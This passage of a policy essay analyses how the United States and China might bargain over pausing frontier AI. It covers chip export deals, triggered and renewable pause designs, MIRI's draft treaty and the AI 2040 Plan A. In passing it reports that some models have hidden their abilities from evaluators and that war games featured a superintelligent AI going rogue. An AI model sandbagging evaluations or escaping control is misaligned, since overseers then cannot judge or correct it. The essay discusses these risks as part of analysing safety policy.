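| Advanced AI chips | United States | More compute for Chinese companies | China would be stronger if the deal failed |
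| Access to American models | United States | Better products and cyber defence | Chinese developers could train on their outputs |
| A share of AI revenue | United States | Growth without frontier models | The United States could stop paying |
| Lower tariffs | Either | Gains for buyers and exporters | A later government could raise them again |
| Rare earths | China | Secure supplies for American factories | Some would go into American weapons |

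China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and missiles, and it has already traded them for changes in export controls. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip, were part of a deal over magnets. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, China suspended new controls on rare earths for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So linking chips to minerals has worked, but neither trade included a limit on AI.

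Much of this could still be traded as part of a package. The United States and China discussed about $60 billion of tariff cuts in Shenzhen in November 2026, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

Access to American models would be harder to offer. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find flaws in their software, but none of them was Chinese. Amodei also turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. American companies could instead offer fixes for the flaws a model finds, which would protect Chinese networks without giving China a tool for attacking American ones.

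### What the H200 decisions show

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20. In return, the US government asked for a quarter of the revenue but not for any restraint on AI.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

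James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first H200 chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent after China began approving imports case by case. The United States had apparently licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers had taken much of their home market. Beijing evidently valued independence from American suppliers more than extra compute at home, so offering access to chips may win fewer concessions from the Chinese government than from Chinese companies.

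On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The rule restricts this offshore computing, which Beijing had preferred to importing chips.

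The timing has at least two plausible explanations. Washington may have wanted something to trade away, since the delay leaves until February to negotiate. Or it may have decided not to sell its best chips and closed a gap in its controls. Ng reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the summit, which is consistent with both. The record suggests that Washington will trade older chips for money or minerals. It doesn't show that Washington would sell its newest chips, or accept a limit on AI in exchange for any chips.

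#### Why chips are a risky way to pay for a pause

A concession that strengthens the rival's AI can undermine the deal it was meant to secure. In the 100-point example, the follower will accept a deal that gives the leader up to 70 points. Suppose the leader offers chips that raise the follower's chance of winning a race from 0.4 to 0.55. The follower now expects 45 points from a race, so it can threaten to leave unless the leader accepts 55 or less. The extra compute would also give the leader less time to respond if the follower cheated.

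The United States could reduce this danger by selling chips that run existing models well but train new ones badly. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. These chips would suit China's plan to spread AI through its economy, but they would still help frontier research somewhat, because developers increasingly use AI agents to do it.

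Some experts reject any trade of chips for safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that safety work requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a half-hearted concession to another country won't work. Brookings likewise opposes offering China better chips in return for restrictions on open models. Sheehan's argument is convincing for testing, which a reluctant government can do badly without anyone noticing. It is weaker for limits on chips or training, because inspectors can count chips whatever the owner's motives.

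The export controls can also hinder an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warns in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that smuggling could leave even Beijing unsure where its chips are. Even if China sincerely wanted a pause, it might then be unable to prove that it was complying. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

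### Designs that need less compensation

Negotiators can also change the limit itself so that neither side needs as large a payment.

| Design | What the United States would accept | What China would accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal limits | Slower frontier development | No open release of its most powerful models | Each side may think it gave up more |
| Triggered limits | A pause once agreed danger signs appear | The same | The signs may appear too late |
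| Short renewable terms | A pause of about a year, then a new decision | The same | Each renewal reopens the bargaining |
| Separate national steps | Only what it would do anyway | Only what it would do anyway | No restraint that depends on the rival |

Unequal limits let each side give up something the other particularly fears. Suppose a slowdown by American laboratories would set the United States back 6 points and benefit China by 7, while keeping powerful Chinese models private would set China back 5 points and benefit the United States by 8. Neither government would act alone, but each would gain 2 points if both acted. However, nobody can measure these values, and Chinese scholars who insist on reciprocity might find different rules for each country hard to defend.

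#### Limits that begin when danger appears

A triggered limit, which takes effect only if tests find that models are dangerous, suits governments that doubt AI is dangerous. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that the next models will be dangerous, and that it would gain 30 points from a pause if they are and lose 10 if they aren't. An unconditional pause is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 points on average, so the government refuses. A pause triggered by perfectly accurate tests would be worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If the tests caught only half of dangerous models and wrongly flagged a tenth of safe ones, the triggered pause would still be worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 points.

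The two governments could agree to pause if tests showed that a model had crossed a set threshold, even if they disagreed about the size of the danger, because a leader who thought it remote would expect never to have to pause. They would still have to agree on the tests and on who runs them. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to test less thoroughly, and some models have already hidden their abilities from evaluators.

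The trigger might also come too late. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and AI companies. In many of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. The players were volunteers, so the games aren't evidence of what governments would do, but they suggest that the trigger should be a sign that appears well before a disaster, such as AI taking over most AI research.

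#### Short terms

Short, renewable terms help when a pause gradually shifts the balance of power. Suppose each year of a pause lowers the leader's chance of winning a later race by 8 percentage points. A three-year pause would lower it by 24 points, more than the 20 points that racing would waste, so the leader would rather race at once. A one-year pause would lower it by only 8 points, and the leader could ask for compensation before renewing.

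*Agreements Have a Clock* gives another reason to keep a pause short. In its main example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months, so a one-year term would end well before that point and a three-year term would run past it. But a short pause gives researchers less time to make AI safer, and companies that expect it to end soon will spend it preparing to race.

#### Separate national steps

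Under Sheehan's own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would test its models and reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, so no bargain would be needed. Officials and scientists would meet to share information about threats and ways of testing for them. Sheehan gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, which would be worth sharing even with an adversary. The United States could learn from China's experience of regulating AI, and China could learn from American research on frontier safety.

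This approach works even if no treaty would benefit both sides, because neither has to compensate the other for steps that already benefit it. The meetings could also make each side less likely to assume that the other is being reckless. But the approach can't produce restraint that is worthwhile only if both countries exercise it. In the earlier break-even example, a year's delay left each country better off if both delayed but worse off if it delayed alone, so governments acting in parallel would never delay. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

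Kokotajlo tentatively suggests a national step that goes further. The United States could require AI companies to spend 80 percent of their compute on serving customers and 20 percent on research and training, which may now take up half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects China to catch up only a little, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. The United States would lose more of its lead if Chinese laboratories relied less on copying than he thinks.

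### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the race instead of slowing it. It would forbid training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Countries would also restrict research towards superintelligence. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

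MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks.

That judgement largely determines whether the draft lies within the zone. In the earlier example, a permanent ban left each side with 30 points, and a race between equals carried a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The ban is better than racing if each side would lose more than about 83 points in a catastrophe, which is less than the value of winning everything. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone should therefore accept these terms, while one who expects AI accidents to be damaging but survivable should refuse them.

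The draft would make Washington's largest advantage almost useless, because American companies could no longer use their extra chips to build better models. It also conflicts with an American strategy that rules out halting technological progress. Beijing would get the same ceilings as Washington and an equal place on the governing council. But it would have to admit inspectors to thousands of small sites, including some in the universities and factories that its economic plan encourages to use AI.

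### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let AI progress continue under joint control. It presents this recommendation as a story in which, without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries agree to avoid a race and open their data centres to each other's auditors |
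| Early 2030s | Both raise a shared ceiling on AI ability at the same rate |
| 2035 | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Development towards superintelligence restarts |

The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the team expects to find 98.5 percent of them. It estimates that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan doesn't last longer. Companies would publish their research methods but not their model files. During the pause, they would use large numbers of expert-level AIs to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

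Plan A includes a trade in which the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because China can read how American models work, but keeps a smaller lead in compute. According to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. The American advantage would drop from ten to one to less than two to one.

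If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more compute for a race than when they signed. To prevent this, Plan A lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Chips could also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If this threat held, the growth in compute would not shorten the response window. Without the threat, a five-year pause would far outlast the limit in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

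#### The objection from Washington

For an American official, the greatest danger is that the deal strengthens China and then fails. Forethought, a research organisation otherwise sympathetic to Plan A, estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's figures imply that each tenfold increase makes a rapid leap to superintelligence about five times as fast. A leap that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the deal failed, China would enter the race with American algorithms and much more compute than it has now.

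The threat to destroy data centres might not prevent this. If China cheated, an American president would have to choose between racing and an exchange that destroyed both countries' new data centres. The plan would also put chip factories and robot industries at risk, so carrying out the threat could wipe out most of both economies. A president who doubted that the AI was dangerous would probably race.

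Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less spare compute for a sudden race and preserve more of the American lead, so it would suit the United States better and China would probably ask for more in return.

#### The objection from Beijing

A Chinese leader might understand the danger of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI that China controls. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would expose sensitive research, constrain China's armed forces and weaken the Communist Party's control. A system of open laboratories and foreign auditors would threaten the party's technological self-reliance even if China caught up with the United States.

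Kokotajlo thinks Beijing would probably refuse a deal at present, but for different reasons. In July he judged that Chinese leaders expected to win in the long run and didn't take loss of control very seriously, though China's September safety framework casts some doubt on the latter. He expects Beijing to become interested once it sees it can't catch up in time, since an enforced tie would then be better than losing. Asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States, because it is ahead.

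Friedman argues more generally that Plan A has no workable terms, because any terms that appealed to Beijing would put off Washington. That would be true if the two were only dividing a fixed prize. If racing also puts both at risk, a compromise can leave both better off, and Kokotajlo says that negotiators could add or remove concessions until they found one. Neither has shown what those terms would be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, adds that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. Without one, neither government could tell how often it would have to accept rulings it disliked about what its own data centres were allowed to do.

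The plan's authors don't expect it to happen by default. According to 80,000 Hours, they estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it happening. Friedman also cites their estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

### Inspecting only the United States

Both proposals put inspectors in both countries. Scher and Thiergart also describe a scenario in which China inspects the United States and receives benefits. In it, an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that superintelligence will come next and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States slows down and lets China verify that it has. China has too few chips to need much monitoring itself. It might also receive the previous generation of American models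 or a share of the economic gains.

Terms that look this generous to China could still be worthwhile for the leader if racing risks war. In the 100-point example, the leader expects 50 points from racing. If racing also brings a 30 percent chance of a war that would cost each side 100 points, the leader expects only 20 and the follower expects zero. The leader would then do better to accept any share above 20, even if it had to admit inspectors and pay for the deal.

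The outcome depends on whether Washington believes the threat. If it thinks Beijing is bluffing, it still expects 50 points from racing and has no reason to accept inspectors. If Washington gives in, later American presidents will have to worry that Beijing has learned to make such threats. Beijing would also face a problem, because the longer it relied on older American models, the less able it would be to replace them if Washington ended the arrangement.
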